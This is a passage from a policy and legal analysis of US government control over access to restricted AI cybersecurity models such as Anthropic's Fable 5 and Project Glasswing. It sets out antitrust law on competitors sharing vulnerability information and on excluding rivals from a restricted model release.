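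Quartz (2026), citing CNBC's reporting, relays a source's claim that Gold Eagle would have the authority to choose which partners get new models. The executive order gives the clearinghouse no such power and mentions joint selection only in the separate, voluntary framework. If the source was right, an office for sorting software flaws had become something close to a licensing agency, though no public document describes it that way. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that it was also unclear how companies would join or how the clearinghouse would protect the information they shared about their software flaws.

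The government's control over access now looks narrower than CNBC's report implied. In October, Anthropic mentioned a government review only for the top tier of its rebuilt verification program. Officials probably don't approve ordinary applicants, but they still seem to have a say in the kinds of access that companies want most, which are permission for the most sensitive uses and first access to new models.

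The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't reveal the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had seen the rules, while the White House had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. Developers who know the rules can plan a release around them while others have to guess, so secrecy helps the large companies even if the rules are neutral.

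The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Comparison with the Wassenaar controls

The government dealt with AI models much more quickly in 2026 than it had dealt with intrusion software in 2015, and mostly in private.

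| | BIS proposal, 2015 | Order of June 12, 2026 | Framework for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public draft | Effective on arrival | Still secret in mid-October |
| Comment | Almost 300 public comments | None before it took effect | Private talks with developers |
| Definition | Public, but much too broad | Two named models | A classified threshold |
| Exemptions | Easier terms for close allies and American subsidiaries | None at first, then a list of US organizations | Not public |
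| Ways to object | Public comments, after which BIS withdrew the draft | Private talks and a customer's lawsuit | The executive order gives no right to sue |

Researchers could read the 2015 draft and explain what was wrong with it, which they can't do with a classified threshold. However, Commerce reversed the June order in 18 days, while the Wassenaar countries took four years to add their exemptions. Private talks can be quick when only one company and one department have to agree, but other developers learned little from them about how to avoid a similar order.

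The Commerce Department couldn't reasonably have asked for public comments before acting on an unfixed gap in a model's safeguards, because the notice would have helped attackers find it. But it could have published its evidence and the standard it applied once Anthropic had closed the gap.

The June order was also far stricter than the export rules for ordinary hacking tools. Under the US rule implementing the Wassenaar Arrangement, a company can send a controlled penetration-testing program to a private hospital in China without applying for a license. The June order, by contrast, stopped a Canadian working in Ohio from using Fable 5 even with all its safeguards on. Fable 5 may be more dangerous than a penetration-testing program, but surely not by enough to justify such a large difference in the rules.

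### Should officials choose?

The best argument for a government role is that officials know things a developer can't. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign state has infiltrated a company, or which water systems that state is preparing to attack. Semafor reported that the US was worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic could check that company's security practices, but it probably couldn't find out what American spies had learned about the company. This is a good reason to let officials object to a particular partner or suggest one the developer has overlooked. It is a weaker reason to let them choose all the partners, because the developer usually knows more about who can make good use of the model.

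Officials also have no competing security product to sell, which removes one conflict of interest in the labs' own programs. They should be easier to hold to account too, since Congress can question them and courts can overrule them. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators asked what standards the administration used, which laws it relied on, and whether affected companies would get notice, a chance to present evidence, and an appeal. A company that Anthropic turned away couldn't force it to answer such questions. But officials are accountable in practice only if they answer, and the framework was still secret more than two months later.

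Secrecy also makes favoritism easier. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*) that a vague definition and a say in choosing partners gave the executive branch "a great deal of discretion", which it could use against companies. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access before an election, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back its rival's.

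These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying since February to treat as a supply-chain risk. That doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Still, a government that keeps its criteria secret can't easily show that it treats companies it dislikes the same as others.

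A business could also use the process against a competitor. Amazon is unlikely to have done so here, because it sold access to Anthropic's models and lost business from the shutdown. But other companies now know that a private warning to officials can get a competitor's model pulled from the market within hours. Requiring officials to show the developer the evidence before or immediately after they act would make it harder to get away with an exaggerated complaint.

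Officials can also use approval to get other things they want. The James Madison Institute argues that if the government is the only thing standing between a lab and its revenue, it can demand concessions that may start out harmless but end up restricting what a model can say. On June 30, the day the order ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for government research. Most of this seems useful, and some of it continued work begun nearly two years earlier. But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have offered anyway.

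Even critics of the June order mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and court review. An order could, for example, expire after ten days unless officials gave a judge written reasons for extending it. Under that rule, Commerce could still have acted on June 12, but it would soon have had to justify keeping Fable 5 offline over a flaw that older models could also find.

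### Foreign governments and companies

The June order came ten days after Anthropic announced new Glasswing partners from more than 15 countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban applied to foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff then needed a US license to use the model.

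According to Semafor, European officials and other American allies were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and criticizing Europe for not having a strong AI industry of its own.

Legion LegalTech's lawsuit shows how the order could affect a private company, since a firm with staff in two countries can't easily rely on a tool that only some of them may use. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order gave governments a reason to want AI that Washington can't switch off, which undercuts the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, also objected to limits on access and warned that the country would depart from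 its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June order. The rise is evidence of what investors expected, but it doesn't show how many customers switched. Still, the danger is real, because a foreign company can download a Chinese open-weight model and keep using it whatever the US government decides.

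Excluding allies also weakens American security, because Americans use foreign software and equipment. If a German company makes the controllers in an American factory, the factory is safer when that company can find and fix flaws in them. Nationality is a poor guide to who can be trusted with a model, since a rule based on it would have excluded the German company in June and admitted an American firm with careless staff. Officials could instead ask foreign partners to meet the same security requirements as American ones and refuse any they have specific intelligence about.

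Washington still shares some sensitive findings with its closest allies. For example, it briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found, while companies in countries with weaker ties to Washington received only the public statement.

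## Antitrust law on sharing information between competitors

Project Glasswing asked its partners, some of which are direct competitors, to share what they learned. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell rival security products, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft run rival cloud platforms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, applies to agreements to exchange information as well as agreements on price. Defenders can legally tell each other nearly everything they need to, but their discussions could easily move on to subjects that expose their companies to lawsuits.

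### How an exchange can raise prices

Firms can keep prices high without ever agreeing on a price. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each earns $10 million a week while both charge a high price. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If one firm cuts its price, it wins customers and earns $16 million a week until its rival notices. The rival then cuts its own price, and from then on both earn $6 million a week. The first firm therefore gains $6 million for each week before the rival notices and loses $4 million for each week afterwards. If it looks 26 weeks ahead and the rival takes T weeks to notice, the price cut pays only if

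6 × T > 4 × (26 − T),

so T has to be more than about 10 weeks. A firm that expects to go unnoticed for three months will cut its price, and customers will benefit. If the firms send each other weekly sales reports, T is about 1 and neither firm will bother.

Information about costs can do similar damage. Suppose two security companies bid to scan a customer's code, and each scan costs the first company $30 and the second $40. If the first company doesn't know its rival's cost, it might bid $35 to be fairly sure of winning. If it knows that the rival can't bid below $40 without losing money, it can safely bid $39, and the customer pays $4 more.

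### From lumber to oil

The U.S. Supreme Court first ruled on this kind of exchange in *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921). An association of hardwood manufacturers ran what it called an "Open Competition Plan". The plan's 365 members had only 5% of the country's hardwood mills but produced a third of its hardwood. Every day, each member sent the association exact copies of its orders, including the buyer's name. Every week, the association sent all members a list of every sale and its price. Its inspectors checked how members graded their wood, so that members could compare prices for the same quality. The members also met 49 times in about a year. Before meetings, they reported how much they expected to produce over the next two months, and the association's statistician sent out suggestions about future prices and production.

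The members had never promised to charge a particular price. They blamed rising prices on heavy rain and on low stocks after the First World War, and pointed out that outsiders' prices had risen too. The Court still found a violation, reasoning that members would tend to follow their shrewdest competitors and that the reports made "the discovery of price reductions inevitable and immediate". In terms of the example above, the reports brought T close to zero. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that small mills needed this kind of information to compete with large ones.

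Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925) that another trade association's information sharing was legal. The association's 22 companies made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring, a much larger market share than the hardwood plan's members had. But the association reported only completed sales, left out the buyers' names, and eventually stopped identifying the mills. It published its statistics in trade journals that at least 90% of the buyers read. Members discussed the industry's problems at meetings, but not prices, and they usually charged less than non-members.

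The association also gave its members average production costs and a booklet of freight rates. Members could all have arrived at the same price by adding together the average cost, the freight rate and a standard profit. The government suspected that this was the purpose, because earlier versions of the association had planned to charge cost plus 10%. The Court accepted that firms could use the data this way but found no evidence that these firms had done so.

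In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the exchange was much less organized. Eighteen companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. A company would ask a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the competitor usually answered, expecting the same favor in return. The Supreme Court found a violation even though prices were falling and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. It concluded that the exchanges had kept prices from falling further. Boxes made to the same specification were interchangeable, and buyers wouldn't order more boxes just because they were cheaper, so a seller had little to gain from a price cut that its competitors would match.

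The Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that exchanging current prices isn't always illegal, although some lawyers had concluded from its earlier decision that it was. It explained that exchanging prices can sometimes make a market more competitive, and that the result depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. In that case, makers of plasterboard had telephoned each other to check whether customers were telling the truth about lower offers elsewhere. They argued that they needed to check because another statute let them give one customer a special discount only to match a competitor's offer. The Court didn't accept this excuse, but it upheld the reversal of their criminal convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to presume intent from the effect on prices.

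*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied these ideas to buyers of labor. Roberta Todd, a geologist at Exxon, sued 14 oil companies that together employed 80% to 90% of the industry's managers, professionals and technical staff. She alleged that they held down pay by exchanging detailed salary surveys, including their budgets for future raises, and meeting to discuss them. The companies had matched their job titles to make the figures comparable, and employees couldn't see the results. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it, holding that an exchange can violate section 1 by itself if it harms competition. The appeals court ruled only on Todd's allegations, so it didn't decide whether the companies had broken the law.

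### The factors courts weigh

An exchange of information can do the most harm when a few firms sell nearly identical products and customers can't easily buy less. But market share alone doesn't decide whether an exchange is legal. The flooring makers, who had 70% of their market, won their case, while the hardwood makers, who had a third of theirs, lost.

The type and age of the information separate those two cases better. Information about prices, costs, output and plans is sensitive, especially when it is current, concerns the future, or identifies a particular firm or customer. From 1996, the federal antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for price and cost surveys in health care, which many other industries followed. A survey was safe if an outsider ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than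 a quarter of the data behind it. The agencies withdrew this rule in 2023. Doha Mekki of the Justice Department argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms could make old data valuable to competitors. That argument should worry AI developers' partners in particular, because they have excellent tools for working out what a competitor's anonymous data reveal.

Who sees the information also matters. Flooring buyers could use the published statistics to find a better price, but Exxon's geologists couldn't use the surveys to ask for a raise because they couldn't see them.

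The purpose of an information exchange helps a court predict its effects, but a good purpose doesn't make an exchange legal if it mainly raises prices. Security companies can reasonably explain why they need to discuss a flaw, but it's hard to think of a security reason for discussing discounts.

### How the agencies treated cybersecurity

In October 2000, the Department of Justice (2000) reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, for energy companies to exchange security information. The companies would share good practices, such as how to test a system for weaknesses, and report flaws they had found in particular products to each other and to the manufacturers. The institute hoped to eventually add warnings about attacks in progress.

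The institute promised that participants would not discuss equipment prices, their own capacity or their future plans. Nobody would recommend for or against a vendor, and each company would make its own buying decisions. The Department replied that, on those terms, it was "not presently inclined" to take action, and that the plan might help competition by making security cheaper.

The plan was also open, without discrimination, to every company directly involved in producing or distributing energy, with separate types of membership for suppliers and security vendors. Glasswing's partners can cite this letter to defend sharing information about flaws with each other, but it offers weaker support for limiting that sharing to a group that Anthropic selected.

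In 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission made the same point more generally in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that antitrust law neither is nor should be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their examples were highly technical, such as a string of data that identifies a piece of malware, or the internet address an attack comes from. Competitors can use such information to block attacks but not to set prices. Lawrence, in *Soft on Crime*, considers the statement redundant. It does mostly repeat the 2000 letter, but the repetition was probably useful because some companies were hesitating to share information after their lawyers had warned them about it.

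### The 2015 exemption

The next year, Congress turned this policy into law with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its antitrust exemption is in the U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It allows private companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and to help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, without violating federal antitrust law or state antitrust law consistent with it. They must do so to protect an information system or the data on it.

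Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a "cyber threat indicator" can be any security vulnerability or any method of exploiting one. So if CrowdStrike finds a zero-day in a program that Palo Alto Networks also uses, it can share both the details of the flaw and a working exploit with its competitor. A "defensive measure" can be a patch or a firewall rule, but not a tool that breaks into or damages somebody else's system without permission.

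Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the act doesn't permit companies to fix prices, divide up or monopolize markets, or boycott anyone. It also doesn't permit them to exchange price or cost information, customer lists, or "information regarding future competitive planning". Companies that share under the act must also protect what they receive, follow any lawful restrictions the sender sets, and remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

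Under the act, sharing information with one company doesn't entitle that company or any other to similar information. But an excluded company could still sue over an agreement to keep it out, because the act doesn't permit boycotts.

The act fits ordinary flaws much better than flaws in an AI model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. The act defines a "security vulnerability" as anything that could help someone defeat a "security control", which protects an information system or the information on it. Suppose Amazon had told OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. A model's refusal to write an exploit mostly protects other people's systems, not the model itself. A court could decide that the refusal is still a security control, but a company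 couldn't be sure of that before sharing the method.

AI policy researcher Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording covers research shared between AI developers. But in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he recommends an express exemption because that coverage is uncertain.

The exemption also now depends on short extensions. Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. According to JD Supra's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, it stayed expired until November 12 and lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. Congress then renewed it until September 30, 2026. That September, lawmakers put a further extension to December 11 into a stopgap spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, *Business groups mount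 fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) gave December 11 as the current expiry date, so the extension had taken effect.

The House included a ten-year renewal in its annual defense bill, but the Senate's version left it out. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, first wants limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. This dispute has little to do with antitrust. On December 8, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill that includes an extension, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*.

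If the act lapses again, it will still protect anything companies shared under it beforehand. New exchanges would fall under ordinary antitrust law, which the agencies have long interpreted as allowing this kind of sharing, so the antitrust risk would rise only a little. But companies would also lose the act's protection from other lawsuits and public disclosure, and the Congressional Research Service warns that they may share less as a result.

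### Less guidance than before

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which dated from 2000. The guidelines explained that the agencies would normally judge an information exchange under the rule of reason, weighing its harms to competition against its benefits. They also included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would rarely challenge, such as those whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market, or research projects when at least three other groups could do comparable work.

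The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the FTC, dissented. In 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaborations. The guidelines never bound the courts, so the withdrawal didn't make any exchange illegal. But lawyers can no longer use the guidelines' figures to reassure clients, and the 2014 cybersecurity statement lost part of its basis, since it quoted the guidelines at length.

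According to Felstead, fear of an investigation can deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when they would probably win in court. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. That is possible, but a company has many other reasons not to give a competitor its unreleased model.

A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", as the Electric Power Research Institute did. The company describes its plan in writing before acting on it, and answers the Department's questions. The Department then either states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan or declines to give a view. The FTC issues similar statements, called advisory opinions.

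A favorable letter is reassuring but doesn't grant immunity. The Department can change its mind if the plan turns out to harm competition, and private parties can still sue for three times their losses. The Department publishes the request and its answer, although companies can ask it to withhold sensitive material.

Delay is a bigger problem for security work. The linux-distros mailing list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, so partners can't wait for a letter about each flaw. They could instead get one review of an entire sharing program, as the energy companies did. The agencies can also move quickly. In 2020 they promised answers within seven days on projects to deal with COVID-19.

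The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research. It requires courts to use the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. However, Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't cover two AI developers that agreed to delay a dangerous model.

### Europe's rules

The 2015 act does not affect European law, and Glasswing has partners in more than 15 countries. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors, a single disclosure to a competitor at a meeting can violate Article 101, the EU's counterpart to section 1. The authorities presume that a competitor still in the market uses what it heard, unless it clearly objects or reports the disclosure.

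The Commission doesn't have to prove any effect on the market when competitors exchange the most sensitive information, which includes intended prices, future capacity, business strategy, and features of future products that matter to customers. The rules also cover indirect exchanges, such as when competitors pass information through a shared supplier.

Technical discussions between competitors can break antitrust law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over meetings about technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but wasn't fined because it had reported the others. The carmakers were allowed to develop the technology together, but not to agree on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid or assure each other that nobody would clean exhaust much better than the law required. Security companies would be doing much the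 same thing if they assured each other that nobody would patch flaws in less than 30 days.

### What access partners can tell each other

The table sorts four things that one partner might tell a competing partner, from safest to riskiest.

| Information | How a competitor could use it | Does the 2015 act cover it? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in code they both use | Fix the flaw | Yes | Very low |
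| The date for releasing the patch | Release its own patch the same day | Probably | Low |
| A product roadmap | Delay or redesign its own product | No | High |
| The price it pays for model access | Estimate the partner's costs before bidding | No | Very high |

A partner that kept a flaw secret could repair its own product and advertise it as safer than its competitor's. A partner that discloses the flaw gives up that advantage. Customers lose a little competition but gain much more from having both products repaired.

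A patch date is harder to classify because it is a future plan, which competitors normally shouldn't discuss. Partners have a good reason to discuss it, since an embargo works only if they release their fixes together. But they should set the date by how long it takes to prepare the patches. If they delay it so that a slow company doesn't look bad, they protect that company while leaving users exposed for longer. They should also discuss only the patch for the shared flaw, not the rest of their release schedules.

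Sharing product roadmaps can weaken competition between companies even if nobody promises anything. If a security company learns that its main competitor won't launch an AI scanner until next autumn, it can take its time over its own. The FTC once took action against two hair restoration companies that had told each other about future products, discounts and expansion plans. According to the National Law Review, the FTC didn't allege that this had led to any agreement.

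Sharing a model's published price is harmless because anybody can look it up, but a competitor could use a privately negotiated discount to estimate a company's costs and bid higher, like the firm that bid $39 instead of $35. *Todd* shows that antitrust law also protects sellers from buyers who exchange prices, so partners could still face legal risk if they compared discounts only to get a better deal from Anthropic. Discounts are legally riskier to discuss than roadmaps, because courts and agencies have treated price information with the most suspicion for a century. A leaked roadmap could well do customers more harm, though, since model access is only one of a security company's costs.

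Partners can also exchange information through Anthropic, without meeting. Anthropic collects product plans from the security companies that apply for access. If it passed one applicant's plans to another, and both expected it to do so, all three could be liable. That gives Anthropic a legal reason to keep applications away from the staff who build and sell its own scanner.

When partners share information about flaws and patches, they can reduce the antitrust risk by sending engineers instead of sales managers to meetings and keeping a written agenda. If they want to compare more sensitive information, such as how much they spend checking false alarms, a neutral body could collect old figures and publish only an average. The flooring makers' association worked much like this.

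The same distinctions apply to Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement in December that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A weakness that helps someone defeat encryption probably counts as a security vulnerability, so the 2015 act should cover what the two companies told each other about it. Keeping their methods secret has an obvious security purpose, and upgrading their own encryption by the same date is unlikely to harm customers. There is no sign that they also agreed to hold back the models that found the weaknesses. If they had, they would have needed a much better legal defense, because two competitors would have been jointly restricting what they sell.

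## Antitrust law on shutting rivals out

Competitors that share information about security flaws usually help their customers, but a company they leave out may fall behind. In 2026, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Project Glasswing risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. She thought a court might treat it as an illegal exchange of information between competitors, or as a group boycott of everyone outside it.

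Her boycott argument is that the partners could secure their products before their rivals could. Google could use the model to make its browser safer but smaller browser makers could not, and smaller security firms lacked the access CrowdStrike had. Once attackers had a similar model, the outsiders' products would be easier to break into. She added that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not among the partners, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided whose infrastructure was critical.

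Singh also suspected that safety might be partly an excuse. In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and little harm followed when it released the model. But she didn't call Glasswing illegal, and she accepted that some cooperation was justified. She wanted the Justice Department to review the program in advance, including how long access would stay exclusive and what partners could use the model for.

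Singh wrote that Glasswing "clearly constitutes a concerted action". That is true of the information sharing, but it doesn't follow that the participants agreed on whom to leave out. If Anthropic made that choice alone, there was no boycott, and an excluded company would have to bring a much harder claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

### One supplier or a group?

A supplier that signs contracts with 50 customers has made 50 agreements, and section 1 applies to each. But a contract that gives Google access to a model isn't a promise to deny access to Google's competitors. To prove a boycott, an excluded company has to show that at least two firms agreed not to deal with it.

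Competitors can reach such an agreement through a company they all deal with, without ever meeting. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The shared company is the hub, and its contracts with the competitors are the spokes. The competitors must also have an understanding with each other, called the rim, because without it there are only separate contracts.

In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us wanted toy makers to stop selling their usual products to warehouse clubs, which charged less. No toy maker wanted to give up those sales while its competitors kept them, so Toys "R" Us carried assurances from one to another until several big makers, including Mattel and Hasbro, went along. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had conspired. The best evidence was that going along would have hurt each toy maker unless the others did the same.

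The partners' decision to join Glasswing is no such sign. Each partner had a good reason of its own to join, because access to Mythos Preview was worth having whether or not that partner's competitors also had it.

Using the same supplier isn't enough either. The law firm A&O Shearman describes a 2024 ruling on guests' claim that casino hotels using the same pricing software had conspired to raise room prices. The judge dismissed the case because the guests hadn't shown that the hotels acted in parallel or alleged that the software pooled the hotels' private data. According to a summary in ProMarket's *Antitrust and Competition*, the economists Roger Blair and Javier Donna treat information exchange as stronger evidence of a conspiracy if the data are sensitive and each firm shares on the understanding that its competitors will too. Glasswing's partners may well have had such an understanding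 about flaws, but it would mostly be evidence of an agreement to share, which is usually legal when the information concerns security.

The table gives some things that an excluded company might find in Anthropic's and its partners' files.

| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drew up the list and told partners who else was on it | Separate contracts |
| Partners sent each other flaws and scanning methods | An agreement to share information |
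| One partner asked Anthropic to refuse a competitor, and Anthropic agreed | An agreement between those two firms, which a court would judge under the rule of reason |
| Competing partners told Anthropic they would join only if it refused certain others | A hub-and-spoke boycott, possibly illegal per se |

The last two rows differ because the Supreme Court ruled in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule on boycotts covers only agreements between direct competitors. Anthropic and CrowdStrike were mainly supplier and customer in April. Google also develops AI models, so Google and Anthropic would face greater legal risk if they agreed to refuse a third AI developer.

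Attempts to hide a conversation would also help a plaintiff. DLA Piper (2026) describes a case about frozen potato prices in which the plaintiffs say there were instructions to use text messages to avoid leaving a record.

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic made separate contracts with its partners. Anthropic announced the program as its own, and nothing it published in April gave partners a vote on new members. It admitted companies that compete directly with each other in both cloud computing and security. Mozilla also had the model, so Google didn't keep it from a rival browser maker. The program quadrupled within two months, which partners trying to protect an advantage would presumably have resisted.

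In June, Anthropic wrote that conversations within the software industry and with governments had "informed how we've expanded the program". A plaintiff could ask what, if anything, partners suggested. A suggestion to add more water companies would be harmless, but a partner's opinion of its own competitor would not be. A plaintiff could also ask about Google and Amazon, whose stakes in Anthropic give them more opportunity to be heard than an ordinary customer has.

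Plaintiffs can try to build a case without any private documents. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. They claim the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They rely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and the other companies' replies to it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That approach would not work for Glasswing without more evidence, because no partner has publicly agreed to keep anyone out.

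### If the partners did agree

But if emails showed that the partners had decided the list together, Glasswing would look like a facility that a group of companies controls and their competitors want to use. Courts have dealt with such facilities for over a century.

*United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1912, concerned control of rail access to the city. Twenty-four railroads met at St. Louis, about half of them on the other side of the Mississippi. Fourteen railroads jointly owned a company that had bought both railway bridges, the main ferry company and the connecting tracks. A new railroad could become an owner only if all the existing owners agreed. The Court said that companies could ordinarily build a joint terminal and exclude others, because those others could build their own. But the river and hills at St. Louis made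 building another terminal impossible, so the Court required the company to act as the "impartial agent" of every railroad that needed its terminal.

The Court left the terminal company intact because a single system was efficient. It ordered the owners to let any railroad become an owner on equal terms, or use the tracks without becoming one. A railroad that couldn't get fair terms could go to a judge.

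Outsiders to Glasswing had more options than railroads that needed to cross the river at St. Louis, because they could apply to OpenAI or use public models. Anthropic's lead also lasted only months, while the river was a permanent obstacle.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) is more useful to an excluded company. The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news with each other and could not give it to outsiders before publication. The board could admit an applicant for free if it didn't compete with any member. If it did compete with a member and that member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10% of everything AP had charged members in the same field since 1900. A new morning paper in New York would have owed $1.4 million.

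AP answered that other news agencies existed and that a newspaper could survive without its service. The Court rejected this defense, because an agreement among competitors to handicap a rival can be illegal even if the rival can get by. This removes the main objection to comparing Glasswing with St. Louis. Glasswing also had something like AP's ban on giving news to outsiders, since Anthropic at first limited what partners could say about their findings outside the program. But Anthropic had an obvious security reason for that limit, and Glasswing's known criteria don't mention competition, whereas AP's rules were hard only on applicants that competed with members. In 2022, a federal appeals court distinguished the AP case on similar grounds when the journalist Kjersti Flaa sued the Hollywood Foreign Press Association. In the excerpt in Go Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, the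 judges stress that AP had explicitly excluded competitors and forbidden members to deal with outsiders.

The order in the AP case would make a good rule for any restricted release. AP could still be selective, but members had no say in applications from their own competitors, and AP could not consider how a new member would affect competition. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt both conditions immediately, with almost no loss of security.

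The complaint that Anthropic never gave reasons or offered appeals is legally weaker than it might seem. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, and repeatedly refused to tell him why. One of his two firms soon stopped operating. The Court ruled for Silver because a group of competitors had cut him off from something he needed. A federal law let the exchange regulate its members, which might have excused the boycott if the exchange had given Silver notice and a chance to answer.

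Antitrust law doesn't itself require a fair process, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Some lower courts had concluded that any group of competitors had to offer a fair hearing. In that case, about 100 office supply shops ran a joint wholesaler, which expelled one of them without notice or explanation. Under the ruling, whether an exclusion is legal doesn't depend on whether there was a hearing. An excluded company therefore can't win simply because Anthropic described no way to appeal. But a developer that didn't put its reasons in writing will find it harder to persuade a judge that they were good.

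The same decision limits the per se rule. The Court said expelling a member from a purchasing group was not illegal per se unless the group had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". The expelled shop had lost about $10,000 a year in rebates but could still buy from the wholesaler at the ordinary price. Partners with a model that nobody else could match might meet the Court's condition for a few months. But unlike most boycotts that courts have condemned automatically, Glasswing had a plausible benefit, so a judge would probably apply the rule of reason. This is hard to predict with confidence. Orrick's *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026) calls the per se rule on boycotts the most confused area of antitrust doctrine.

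Singh also worried that the partners' best practices could become industry standards that keep others out. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had refused its seal of approval and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for heaters without the seal. The Court let the case go ahead. Anthropic planned to help write security recommendations, including for regulated industries. If banks began to buy only software that a Mythos-class model had scanned, a company without access to such a model couldn't sell to them. A standard that accepts any equally good test would avoid this problem.

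### If Anthropic decided alone

A company acting alone can usually choose whom to sell to. The Supreme Court said so in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that cut off shops for charging less than it wanted. The Court made an exception for a company that aims to create or keep a monopoly. Hovenkamp explains in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that the exception usually concerns a dominant firm that controls an important technology and either keeps it from rivals or offers it to them only on discriminatory terms.

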